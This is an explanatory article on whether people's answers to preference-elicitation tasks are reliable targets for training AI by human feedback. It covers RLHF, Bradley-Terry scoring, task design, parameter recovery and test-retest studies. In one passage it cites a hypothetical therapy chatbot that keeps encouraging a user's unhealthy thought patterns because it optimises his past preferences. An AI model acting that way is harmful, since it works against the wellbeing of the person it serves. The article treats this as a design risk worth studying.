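# Reliability of elicited models of human values as targets for training AI on human feedback

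## How answers to elicitation tasks become a training target

Developers who want an AI system to act on human values usually find out what those values are by asking people. An elicitation task is a set of questions or choices that researchers use to infer what people value. For example, researchers may ask people which of two chatbot answers is better, which of two patients should get a kidney, or whether they would take a gamble or a sure sum of money. The researchers then fit a value model to the answers. This model is a formula or neural network that scores options by how much people value them, and its parameters are the numbers estimated from the answers. Once a developer trains an AI system to produce whatever the value model scores highly, those parameters are the system's target.

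Whether answers to elicitation tasks make a good training target depends partly on how consistently people answer. Someone asked to choose between two patients might pick patient A today and patient B next week. Psychologists and political scientists have documented this sort of inconsistency since the 1960s.

### From a question to a trained system

The most common version of the procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a developer fits a value model to human judgments and trains an AI system to produce outputs that the model scores highly. A value model used this way is called a reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers to user requests. It then trained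 its language model GPT-3 to imitate these answers.

The elicitation task came next. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used the comparisons from all the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In the last step, the language model answered some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No human rated answers in this step, so the contractors' rankings affected the language model only through the reward model's scores. The researchers also penalised the language model for straying too far from the imitation-trained version, to keep it from over-optimising those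 scores.

This recipe is four years old, but *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, still describes RLHF in much the same steps. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without generating new answers during training. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists other variants, including Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each output. All of these methods still depend on the answers people gave.

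### Weights, traits and pooled scores

Value models differ in what their parameters mean. The easiest to interpret describe one person with a few feature weights. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, describing each patient by features such as years of life gained and number of dependents. A model of one participant's choices multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The weights show what the person seems to care about.

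Economists and psychologists more often estimate parameters that describe how someone handles outcomes in general. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) give the example of a person who takes a sure $800 over an 85% chance of $1,000, although the gamble is worth $850 on average. This is risk aversion, and a risk-aversion parameter measures its strength. Loss aversion is the factor by which a loss outweighs a gain of the same size. Someone with a loss aversion of 2 turns down a coin flip that wins $150 or loses $100, because counting the loss double turns an average gain of $25 into an average loss of $25.

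A reward model for a chatbot pools the judgments of many raters into one network. Ouyang and colleagues trained one with six billion parameters, none of which can be individually interpreted as a value. The model also gives an answer the same score whoever is asking. Any two of the original contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, so on a fair number of prompts the score matched the preferences of some contractors and contradicted those of others. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned the system to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to "human values" in any broader sense.

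### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to scores, researchers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference between their scores:

log [ P(A over B) / P(B over A) ] = score(A) − score(B)

Solving for the probability gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B)))

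If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. As the gap between their scores grows, the higher-scoring option's chance approaches 100%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early paper on training from comparisons, compares this to chess ratings, where the difference in Elo points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other.

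In a kidney choice with made-up weights, each year of life gained adds 0.08 to a patient's score and each dependent adds 0.4. Patient A would gain ten more years than patient B, but B has one more dependent, so A's score is higher by 0.08 × 10 − 0.4 = 0.4. The formula converts that difference into a 60% chance that this participant gives the kidney to A.

The ratio of the two weights, 0.4 to 0.08, means that one dependent offsets five years of life. Their overall size reflects how consistently the person acts on that trade-off. If both weights were doubled, a dependent would still be worth five years, but the chance of choosing A would rise to 69%.

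Researchers see the choices but not the weights, so they look for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Reward models learn the same way. For each comparison, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model scores the preferred answer 0.4 higher than the other, the penalty is about 0.51; if it scores that answer 0.4 lower, the penalty is about 0.91. Training reduces the penalty by raising the preferred answer's score relative to the other's.

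All of this assumes that a score lies behind the choices. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, notes that the formula assumes a rater whose choices vary randomly in the way Bradley and Terry described, and warns that unmodelled bias in a real rater could distort the inferred scores. The answers a task allows also matter, because a task that forces a choice records a preference even when the rater has none or cannot compare the options. The 2017 paper let people rate two options as equally good, which it recorded as an even split, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair.

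### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it under the same conditions gives the same result, and valid to the extent that it captures what it is meant to capture.

A measure can be reliable without being valid. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that raters who judge how "helpful" an answer is may each have something different in mind, such as informative or emotionally supportive. Suppose a user writes that her father has just died, and one chatbot reply lists the paperwork while another offers comfort. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pick the paperwork in January and again in June. A test-retest study, which gives the same people the same task on two or more occasions, would show that this rater is consistent. But if the developer meant "helpful" to cover comfort as well, training on those consistent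 choices would still teach the system the wrong thing.

If a person's answers change at random from one week to the next, the fitted parameters cannot track anything lasting about that person, however well the question is worded. Reliability is also easier to check, so it makes sense to check it first, but reliable answers may still not reflect the person's values.

### What an answer might be

How consistent we should expect a person's answers to be depends on what those answers represent. The most convenient assumption is that the person already holds a preference and the answer reports it. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), quotes a comparison with body temperature, in which the value already exists and people report it as best they can. On this view, a person should give the same answer to the same question every time, apart from slips. If people slip 5% of the time,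 two answers to a two-option question would agree about 90% of the time. The preference should also be the same whether the researcher asks for a choice, a rating or a price.

The Bradley-Terry formula fits better with another reading, in which a person has a stable probability of choosing each option and each answer is a random draw. The kidney participant above picks patient A 60% of the time, so two answers to that question agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), even though the person's values haven't changed. If patient A's advantage were 25 years instead of ten, the chance of choosing A would rise to 83%, and agreement to 72%. Contradictions on close calls are therefore no evidence against the model. The proportion of choices should repeat, and so should the fitted weights. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading for many cases. In their view, a rater who prefers one answer in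 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and training on it can be defensible.

The third possibility is a constructed preference, which a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. The classic evidence comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. Participants saw pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings and chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. One bet offered a high probability of a modest prize, such as a 99% chance of $4, and the other a lower probability of a larger prize, such as a 33% chance of $16. Both carried a small possible loss. About an hour later, participants named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Anyone reporting a stored preference should put the higher price on the bet they chose. Yet 127 of the 173 participants put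 the higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

Careless answering can't explain this. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which each person has one true preference and makes random errors, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. No split of true preferences fitted the data. The closest, half and half, would make the two kinds of contradiction equally common, but 42.5% of responses combined choosing the safe bet with pricing the long shot higher, and 3.1% did the opposite. Their explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount to win and adjusting it downwards, usually not far enough, while a choice between two bets offers no such starting point.

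One participant's answers in a later version, with real payouts, show why this matters for anyone who relies on repeat tests. According to Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of the interview afterwards, he three times chose a near-certain 400 points over a 31% chance of 1,600. He also priced the bets separately three times, valuing the safe one at 400 points each time and the risky one at 500, 650 and 550. His choices always favored the safe bet and his prices always favored the risky one, so a test that repeated only one of the two tasks would show a perfectly consistent ordering and miss the contradiction.

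The problem also occurs outside gambling. Slovic describes a question about two highway safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but at a higher cost per life. When people chose between the two, 67% took the one that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same question with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. A researcher who fitted a weight on lives saved would get a large number from the choices and a small one from the filled-in values, and could not tell from the data which was the real one.

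In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the evidence for these reversals. They ran experiments with money at stake and tried to rule out thirteen possible flaws, but ended up confirming the finding. Later experimenters eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. So people can settle into coherent preferences under pressure, but answering each survey question once doesn't put them under that kind of pressure. If people construct their answers, whether they repeat one depends on how much of the situation stays the same. They may well give the same answer to the same wording and format, but a change of format shifts answers in a predictable direction.

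Some people answer a question even though they have no preference. Such an answer is called a non-attitude, and Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea to a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse. He had data from interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 that coin flips would have produced. If everyone either held a fixed opinion or flipped a coin, only about 30% would have had an opinion. Converse also noticed that the 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers as well as the 1958 answers did. If opinions had changed gradually, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor. The question that best fit this pattern of fixed opinions and random answers was about the roles of government and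 private business in areas like housing, and Converse concluded that the only changes in answers to it were random.

But those of his respondents who had brought up a subject themselves gave much steadier answers to the standard questions about it. A questionnaire's reliability therefore depends on who is answering. The same question can measure one person well and another not at all, so an average over both does not accurately describe either person.

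### The assumption behind a single round

A single round of answers cannot show whether a participant had a stored preference, leaned 60% toward one option, formed a judgment on the spot or chose at random, because the data record only which option was chosen. Boerstler and colleagues note that surveys of moral preferences for AI almost always question each participant only once, which is risky unless people would give the same answers later.

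*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes one interpretation of reward modelling, in which the developer learns a person's reward function at some starting time and then trains the system to maximise that same function at every later step. In the paper's example, a therapy chatbot is trained on the current preferences of a user named Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them himself. This approach assumes that one round of answers can stand for what a person will want later, and that assumption needs testing. For it to hold, the answers must express a preference, the fitted parameters must capture that preference, and the preference must last for as long as the system acts on it.

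## Designing a task that can identify the parameters

A parameter is identifiable if different values of it would lead to different answers. This depends on the questions as well as the people answering them. Take the kidney participant with a weight of 0.08 per life year and 0.4 per dependent, and suppose that in every question the patient who would gain ten more years also has two more dependents. That patient's score is always higher by 10 × 0.08 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.6. The difference would also be 1.6 for someone who cared only about life years, with a weight of 0.16, or only about dependents, with a weight of 0.8. The researcher could not tell these three people apart, however many of these questions they answered. To do that, the researcher needs pairs in which life years and dependents vary independently.

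That mistake is easy to avoid. Most other design choices involve giving something up.

### Pairs and ratings

Researchers can ask people to choose the better of two options or to rate each option on a scale. Ratings record how good each option is, but people use scales differently, so one rater's 4 may be another's 3. Paired choices avoid this problem because they don't use a scale. However, they give only relative scores, so they can't show whether all the options are terrible.

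Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had fifteen experts judge 150 Chinese paintings on aspects such as composition and brush technique, both by rating them from 1 to 5 and by comparing them in pairs. They converted each expert's answers into a ranking and measured agreement between the experts using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Agreement was 0.795 for pairs and 0.697 for ratings. Each expert made 3,060 comparisons but only 250 ratings, but Zhao and colleagues report that pairs kept their advantage even when they equalised the number of judgments.

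The ratings were still useful for fixing the scale. Zhao and colleagues chose paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on and used them as anchors. Two statistical methods for converting the paired choices into scores from 1 to 5 differed by an average of 0.28 points without the anchors and 0.16 points with them. These results all concern agreement between experts, and people who agree more with each other don't necessarily repeat their own answers more often.

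The two formats can also produce different winners. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), an early study of chatbot feedback, collected judgments on 500 pairs of answers. Some workers rated each answer separately from 1 to 7, while others saw both answers and either picked one or called them equal. The two formats gave different results for 59% of the pairs. In most of these cases (45% of all pairs), one format produced a tie and the other a winner. In the other 14%, the formats produced opposite winners, which amounts to about a third of the pairs where both formats produced a winner.

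Some of this disagreement is between different annotators. Bansal and colleagues used a separate group of 13 workers for each format, although Zhao and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the same annotators contradict themselves. Even within the comparison format, a fourth worker agreed with the majority of three others only 63% of the time, counting half an agreement when only the worker or only the majority called a tie.

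The feedback format also affected which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from GPT-3.5-Turbo instead of human raters, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers to a prompt. When people compared these picks directly with a reference system's answers, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45% of the time and the rating-trained model's won 39%. When people rated the answers instead, the comparison-trained model no longer led. A developer who evaluates a system in the same format that produced its training data may therefore get an overly favorable result.

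Some researchers fit a single model to both ratings and choices. In *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*, Jaffré, Carrillo and colleagues (2026) had 72 volunteers rate rewards, punishments and efforts, such as getting a chocolate cookie or walking up five flights of stairs, and then choose between them. Their model gives each item a single value, which determines both its rating and how often the person chooses it. These values predicted held-out choices better than the ratings alone did, although the improvement was not statistically significant for choices between two efforts. The model assumes that ratings and choices express the same values apart from noise. That sort of assumption fails for Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets, which people ranked one way when choosing and the other way when pricing.

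### Described cases and real outputs

In the kidney studies, the researchers write the patient descriptions, so they can vary each feature independently. InstructGPT's contractors judged complete answers, which differ in many ways at once. This suits a reward model, since the system will be producing answers of that kind, but it obscures the reasons for each choice. In one pair that Bansal and colleagues examined, workers who compared the two answers preferred one for its density and found the other dull, while workers who rated the answers separately marked the first one down for its density. A model with feature weights could represent this only if someone had thought to include density as a feature.

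The description of a case can leave out details that people care about. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) simulated people whose choices depended on features missing from the fitted model, and found that the model predicted their choices less well as more features were missing. Real participants might also guess at missing details, for example by assuming that a patient with three dependents is young, and might guess differently next time. One compromise is to show real outputs that differ in known ways, such as the same chatbot answer with and without a warning.

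### Allowing "no preference"

A forced choice guarantees an answer to every question, but some of those answers will be close to coin flips. In the 2026 paper *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, people compared pairs of chatbot conversations and could mark them as equally good, which they did for 39 of 96 pairs. On the other 57, their preference matched an automated quality score 72% of the time. If people had been forced to choose and had picked at random in the 39 ties, the match rate would have dropped to about 63%.

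Offering a "no preference" option also helps in a repeat study. People who have no preference can give the same answer both times. If they were forced to choose, they would appear to contradict themselves about half the time.

But people differ in how big a difference they need to see before they state a preference, which adds a new source of disagreement. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two raters judged each of 175 pairs of dialogues and gave the same answer only 47% of the time. Leaving out the ties raised this to 65%. Part of the increase occurs because two people are more likely to agree by chance when there are only two possible answers, but agreement corrected for chance also rose, from 0.19 to 0.30.

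The researcher then has to decide how to handle ties. Bansal and colleagues dropped them when training on comparisons, which discards evidence that the two scores are close. Zhao and colleagues used that evidence when they checked their results with an extended Bradley-Terry model that gives ties their own probability.

### Fixed and adaptive questions

In a fixed task, the researcher chooses the questions in advance or draws them at random. In an adaptive task, each question depends on the answers so far, which researchers call active learning. If someone's first ten answers make it clear that they favour patients with more life years, the next questions can cover trade-offs where the model's estimates are still uncertain. Asking fewer questions costs less and tires people less. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) cites ten recent papers that use active learning to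 collect preferences more efficiently.

Keswani and colleagues argue that moral preferences may violate the assumptions behind active learning. These are that preferences stay the same during the task and don't depend on the order of the questions, that the model has the right form, and that answers aren't too noisy. To test the effect of violating these assumptions, the researchers simulated people with random weights who answered up to 50 comparisons, then measured how often the fitted model agreed with each simulated person on 1,000 new ones. They chose the questions either at random or with one of two adaptive methods. One method chose the pair for which the current model's prediction was least certain. The other, a Bayesian method, chose the question whose answer was expected to be most informative.

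In one set of simulations, the weights changed partway through the task. A person who gets tired might start basing decisions on a single feature, or someone might begin to consider features they had ignored. With five features, the Bayesian method often recovered and overtook random questions within 10 to 20 comparisons of the change. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both adaptive methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the task, and sometimes did worse. An adaptive task chooses its questions based on earlier answers, so the questions are no longer well chosen once those answers are out of date.

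The adaptive methods also lost most of their advantage when the model had the wrong form. When the simulated people followed if-then rules that a weighted sum can't represent, the Bayesian method did slightly better than random questions with many features, and the same or worse with few.

The Bayesian method outperformed random questions even at high noise when a person's weights were fixed and only the final answer was noisy, much as in the Bradley-Terry model. When the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, this advantage disappeared at almost every noise level.

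Keswani and colleagues still consider active learning viable where instability and noise are small. They also suggest fixes, such as discarding the first answers or giving recent ones more weight. But choosing the right fix requires knowing how the person's preferences behave, which is often what the researcher is trying to find out. The simulations had no human participants, so they don't show how often real moral preferences cause these problems.

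For chatbots, adaptive selection may not save much. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested it in online DPO, a variant of DPO in which the model generates new answers during training, and found little or no benefit over random selection. The experiments covered only one selection strategy and models of up to seven billion parameters, so larger models could behave differently.

Fully adaptive tasks also make repeat studies harder to interpret. If participants answer different questions in the second session, a change in the fitted weights could come from the person or from the questions. At least some questions should therefore be identical in every session.

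### Weights and noise

Even a good set of questions leaves the overall size of the weights undetermined. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of choosing an option depends on how large the difference in scores is compared with the noise in the person's answers. With the noise written out as s, the formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[score(A) − score(B)] / s))

Doubling all the weights doubles the difference in scores, which has the same effect on the probability as halving s. The formula usually sets s to 1, so a person who answers more consistently gets larger weights.

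Suppose the kidney participant's fitted weights double between sessions, from 0.08 to 0.16 per life year and from 0.4 to 0.8 per dependent. One dependent is still worth five life years, so the participant may have made the same trade-off and just paid more attention the second time. Researchers should therefore compare ratios of weights across sessions, and treat the overall size of the weights as a separate measure of consistency.

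Ratios become erratic when the weight in the denominator is close to zero. If someone hardly cares about life years, a shift in that weight from 0.01 to 0.002 raises the estimated trade-off from 40 life years per dependent to 200, although the person's choices would barely change. It is safer to rescale the whole set of weights to a standard length before comparing sessions, as Keswani and colleagues did when they measured how far their fitted weights were from the true ones.

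The same problem affects models that combine formats. Jaffré and colleagues note that their model's predictions stay the same if all the item values are multiplied by some number and the scaling factors that convert values into ratings and choices are divided by that number. They advise against interpreting the scaling factors at all.

### Preferences and irrationality

Rescaling the weights doesn't change which option a person prefers. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a more serious problem that can leave even the direction of a preference undetermined.

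A person can be modeled as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. For any reward function, some planner would produce exactly those actions. Someone who always gives the kidney to the patient with more dependents may value dependents and choose well, or may want those patients to lose out and pick the wrong patient every time. More data can't settle which description is right, because the argument already assumes that the observer can predict everything the person does.

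Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule out the second explanation by preferring simpler ones, because it is less contrived than it looks. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Reversing both the reward function and the planner takes very little extra code, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. Some useless explanations are simpler still, including one in which the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. A realistic account of human wants and biases would take a longer program. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, since program length depends on the programming language, and they have to assume a reasonable one.

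We can resolve this ambiguity by assuming something about how people's wants relate to their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, because observation alone can't supply it. The normative assumption in the Bradley-Terry model is that people choose the better option more often than not and that their mistakes are random. This rules out the perverse explanation and fixes the sign of every weight. If the questions are varied enough, it also fixes the ratios between weights. People evidently make such assumptions about each other all the time, since they often agree on who is being irrational.

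The assumption can be wrong, though. A researcher using a model that allows only random mistakes would interpret the high prices that Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants put on risky bets as a taste for large prizes. A researcher who judges the overpricing to be an error can model it separately and remove it. Loss aversion is harder to classify. Someone who turns down a coin flip that wins $150 or loses $100 may be making a mistake or may really mind losses that much. The fitted parameter is the same either way, but an AI system acting for this person should accept the bet in the first case and decline it in the second. Asking the person again won't show which case it is, because biases can be as stable as values.

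### Parameter recovery

Once researchers have settled on a model, they can check whether their task is able to estimate its parameters before they recruit anyone. This check, called parameter recovery, has four steps:

1. Choose the weights of a simulated person, preferably from the range found in real participants.
2. Simulate that person's answers to the planned task, with the same number of questions and a realistic amount of noise.
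3. Fit the value model to the answers as if they came from a real participant.
4. Compare the fitted weights with the ones chosen in step 1, and repeat for many simulated people.

Suppose we plan to ask only 20 questions, which is too few. In ten of them, the patients differ only by ten life years, and in the other ten only by two dependents. The simulated person has weights of 0.08 per life year and 0.4 per dependent, so the patients' scores differ by 0.8 in every question, and the person picks the higher-scoring patient 69% of the time. In each set of ten, that averages about seven times, but six or eight are nearly as likely.

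Suppose the simulated person picks the patient with more life years six times out of ten, and the patient with more dependents eight times out of ten. The log-odds are 0.41 and 1.39, which give fitted weights of 0.041 per life year and 0.69 per dependent. One dependent then appears to be worth 17 life years, when the true figure is five. If the two counts were swapped, one dependent would appear to be worth 1.5 life years. If a real person with these weights did the task twice, we could easily get both results and conclude that the value they place on a dependent, relative to a life year, had changed more than tenfold.

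Across all possible outcomes, the estimated ratio is within a factor of two of the truth only about 34% of the time. In another 35% of cases, at least one weight comes out as zero, negative or infinite. With 100 questions of each kind, the ratio is within a factor of two about 90% of the time. Larger differences between the patients also help. If they differed by 20 years or four dependents, each answer would give about 2.6 times as much information about the weights. But very large differences are useless because everyone picks the same patient.

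*The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* (Pike, Board and colleagues, 2026) tested parameter recovery on five online tasks of 45 to 300 trials, using parameters fitted to about 500 real participants. For most parameters, the correlation between the true and recovered values was above 0.75. Two parameters of the shortest task, a set of 45 gambles, were recovered somewhat less well. The lowest correlation, 0.46, was for sensitivity to reward in a 100-trial task in which only 40 trials could give a reward. When some of the participants repeated that task two weeks later, three of its four parameters showed no reliability. Pike and colleagues point out that recovery probably sets an upper limit on test-retest reliability. If fitting a model can't recover a parameter from a simulated person whose parameters never change, the estimates for real people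 are unlikely to repeat.

Parameter recovery can also show which parameters to leave out. Jaffré and colleagues simulated 1,000 people and estimated the average value each one placed on rewards, punishments and efforts. These estimates had correlations of about 0.9 with the true averages. For the spread of values within each category, the correlations were below 0.5 and remained modest even without noise, so the researchers based their analysis on the averages.

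Researchers should compare the sizes of the recovered and true weights as well as checking how well they correlate. If every recovered weight were exactly half the true one, the correlation would be perfect but every estimate would be wrong.

### When the model has the wrong form

Parameter recovery normally simulates people who follow the same model that the researcher fits, so it can't reveal whether real people follow a different one. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, using the kidney choices that Boerstler and colleagues had collected. Participants in an earlier study had described shortcuts that don't fit a weighted sum of features. Some cared only about whether a patient had dependents, not how many. Others just counted the features that favoured each patient.

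To capture such shortcuts, Cousins and colleagues fitted a model that first transforms each feature, for example by applying a threshold, and then combines the results with a rule such as Bradley-Terry. In the model fitted to one participant's answers, a first dependent mattered far more than a second, and life years gained mattered only for patients with no dependents. A standard weighted-sum model fitted to the same answers missed both patterns.

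Shortcuts like these can make a participant's values seem to change between sessions when they haven't. For example, a participant might add 0.8 to a patient's score for having dependents, however many, and 0.08 for each life year. If the first session mostly compares patients with no dependents to patients with one, a weighted sum fitted to the answers will assign about 0.8 to each dependent, equivalent to ten life years. If the second session mostly compares patients with no dependents to patients with four, it will assign about 0.2, or two and a half life years. The value of a dependent seems to have fallen by three quarters, although the participant applied the same rule both times.

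Predictive accuracy may not show that a model has the wrong form. The two-stage model predicted 90% of held-out choices in both kidney studies, while the weighted sum predicted 90% in the first and 89% in the second. The difference was larger for simulated people programmed to use shortcuts, where the two-stage model predicted 89% and the weighted sum 85%. Cousins and colleagues tested prediction but not stability across sessions, so it remains unclear how much of the instability in the kidney data comes from the form of the model.

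Asking the same questions in every session removes this source of apparent change, because the weighted sum then makes the same error each time, but the weights will still be misleading for new cases. A more flexible model can represent the shortcuts but has more parameters to estimate from the same answers. One flexible model in the comparison, which fits a separate curve to each feature, did worse than the weighted sum on the real data, at 87% and 84%. Cousins and colleagues limited the flexibility of their own model by requiring each transformed feature to move in only one direction, so that more life years could never start to count against a patient.

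Researchers can also extend the recovery check by simulating people who use thresholds and whose values stay fixed, then fitting the weighted sum to two sessions of their answers. If the fitted weights change more between sessions than they do for simulated people who use a weighted sum, the extra change comes from the model's form.

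## Measuring whether the parameters repeat

Even if a task recovers the parameters of simulated people, real people may answer differently the second time they do it. Researchers check for this with a test-retest study.

### Which questions to repeat

Boerstler and colleagues showed each participant 60 pairs of kidney patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs were the same in every session. In the larger of their two studies, each of the six appeared twice per session, alongside 46 random pairs and two attention checks. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used much the same design with about 400 participants and three to five sessions. The repeated pairs let researchers check directly whether people change their answers, and the random pairs add enough variety to fit a model to each session's choices.

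Repeating easy pairs makes people look more stable than they are. Take the same kidney participant as before (0.08 per life year, 0.4 per dependent). If patient A would gain 20 more years than patient B and has two more dependents, the participant picks A 92% of the time. If the participant stopped caring about dependents, that would only fall to 83%. A pair with a real trade-off is much better for detecting this change. If A would gain ten more years but B has three more dependents, the same change would raise the chance of choosing A from 40% to 69%.

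The overall result can therefore depend on the mix of easy and hard pairs. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on the three easy pairs and 87% on the three hard ones, for an average of 93%. With five easy pairs and one hard one, the average would have been 97%. It's better to report results for easy and hard pairs separately.

To find pairs of varying difficulty, Keswani and colleagues tested 17 candidates on 67 people and chose six that produced a wide range of agreement. In the easiest pair, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the hardest, four favoured each. But someone who looks only at dependents will find even a four-four split easy, so the researchers also calculated how difficult each pair was for each participant, based on the gap between the two patients' scores. They took the weights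 for these scores from the pairs that didn't repeat, so that the answers they were testing couldn't influence the measure of difficulty.

### Disguising the repeats

People who recognise a question may repeat their old answer from memory, so both research teams shuffled the order of the features and randomly swapped which patient appeared on the left. Swapping also exposes people who always click on the same side, because they end up choosing each patient about half the time. If each patient always stayed on the same side, these people would look perfectly stable.

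Shuffling the features changes the question slightly. If someone gives extra weight to whichever feature comes first, a new order can change their answer, which will count as instability. That seems right for a training target, since a patient's claim to a kidney shouldn't depend on the layout of the screen. To measure how much the layout matters, researchers can repeat some pairs without shuffling them.

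### Timing

Repeating a question within a session shows how often people contradict themselves over a few minutes, when their values have had little time to change. Repeating it in a later session adds the effect of anything that differs between days, such as mood or a change of mind. If people contradict themselves 15% of the time within a session and 25% between sessions, the passage of days has added 10 percentage points. However, people may remember their answers from a few minutes earlier, which would make the within-session rate too low and exaggerate the difference.

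Choosing the interval between sessions involves a similar compromise, because people may remember their answers after a short interval and their values may change over a long one. Keswani and colleagues' sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. In *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023) tested 50 people on a gambling task and a learning task, then retested them two weeks later. Two weeks is common in this field, but a retest that soon can't show whether the answers will hold for the year or so that a system might rely on them.

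Benrimoh, Fisher and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Barriers and solutions to the adoption of translational tools for computational psychiatry* that it was not yet clear which parameters should fluctuate, or over what timescale. They also warned that people's strategies can become more habitual as they repeat a task. As Pike and colleagues point out, high test-retest reliability would be a bad sign for a parameter meant to track something like daily mood.

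### Attention checks and dropout

Boerstler and colleagues used attention checks, which are questions with only one sensible answer. They included patients who would lose a decade of life from a transplant, and dropped any session in which a participant gave one of them the kidney. In the larger study, they also asked participants to confirm each choice. On the repeated pairs, participants went back instead of confirming less than 2% of the time, so misclicks probably explain little of the instability.

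Researchers shouldn't exclude people for contradicting themselves on the repeated questions, since those contradictions are what the study is meant to measure. Excluding very slow answers may also unintentionally remove some of the instability. Both kidney studies discarded answers with extreme response times, but Boerstler and colleagues found that on hard pairs, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice.

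Dropout is a bigger problem. Boerstler and colleagues recruited 82 people, of whom 29 answered everything, and analysed the 52 who answered at least half. Keswani and colleagues started with 1,410 participants and analysed the 404 with at least three valid sessions, of whom 132 had all five. Pike and colleagues invited people back only if they hadn't skipped trials or pressed the same key throughout, and retested 115 of 548.

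If careful people are more likely to return for later sessions, the results will overstate stability. Suppose half the recruits give their usual answer 95% of the time and the other half 75%, an average of 85%. If 50% of the steadier group and 20% of the other group finish the study, the average among finishers is 89%. The bias could also go the other way, for instance if people who click through quickly find it easier to keep coming back. Researchers can partly check for bias by repeating questions within the first session and comparing the consistency of people who later dropped out with that of people who stayed.

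### Response stability

The simplest statistic is response stability, the share of presentations of a question on which a person gives their most frequent answer:

response stability = times the person chose their usual option / times the question appeared

Someone who picks patient A in eight presentations out of ten has a response stability of 80%. The minimum is 50%, but someone choosing by coin flip will usually score higher, because one side tends to come up more often by luck. The expected score for coin-flipping is 75% with two presentations, 66% with six and 62% with ten. In Keswani and colleagues' study, people saw each repeated pair six times if they completed three sessions and ten times if they completed five, so the two groups' scores aren't quite comparable.

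Response stability is also higher than the chance that two answers match. Someone who picks A 86% of the time would give the same answer twice only 76% of the time.

The statistic also doesn't depend on the order of the answers. A person who chooses A in five sessions and then B in the next five scores 50%, the same as someone who alternates. The first person may have changed their mind for good, while the second seems to have no settled view.

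### Agreement between session models

Response stability covers only the repeated questions. To find out whether a person's answers imply the same values more generally, researchers can fit a model to each session and compare the models' predictions on new questions. Keswani and colleagues did this with 10,000 random pairs of patients. They then corrected for chance, giving a measure called model stability:

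model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A score of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

This statistic ignores how probable each predicted choice is. If one model gives patient A a 51% chance of being chosen and the other gives A a 99% chance, they count as agreeing. Doubling every weight in a model doesn't change the statistic either. The result also depends on which pairs are used, since models agree more often on easy pairs.

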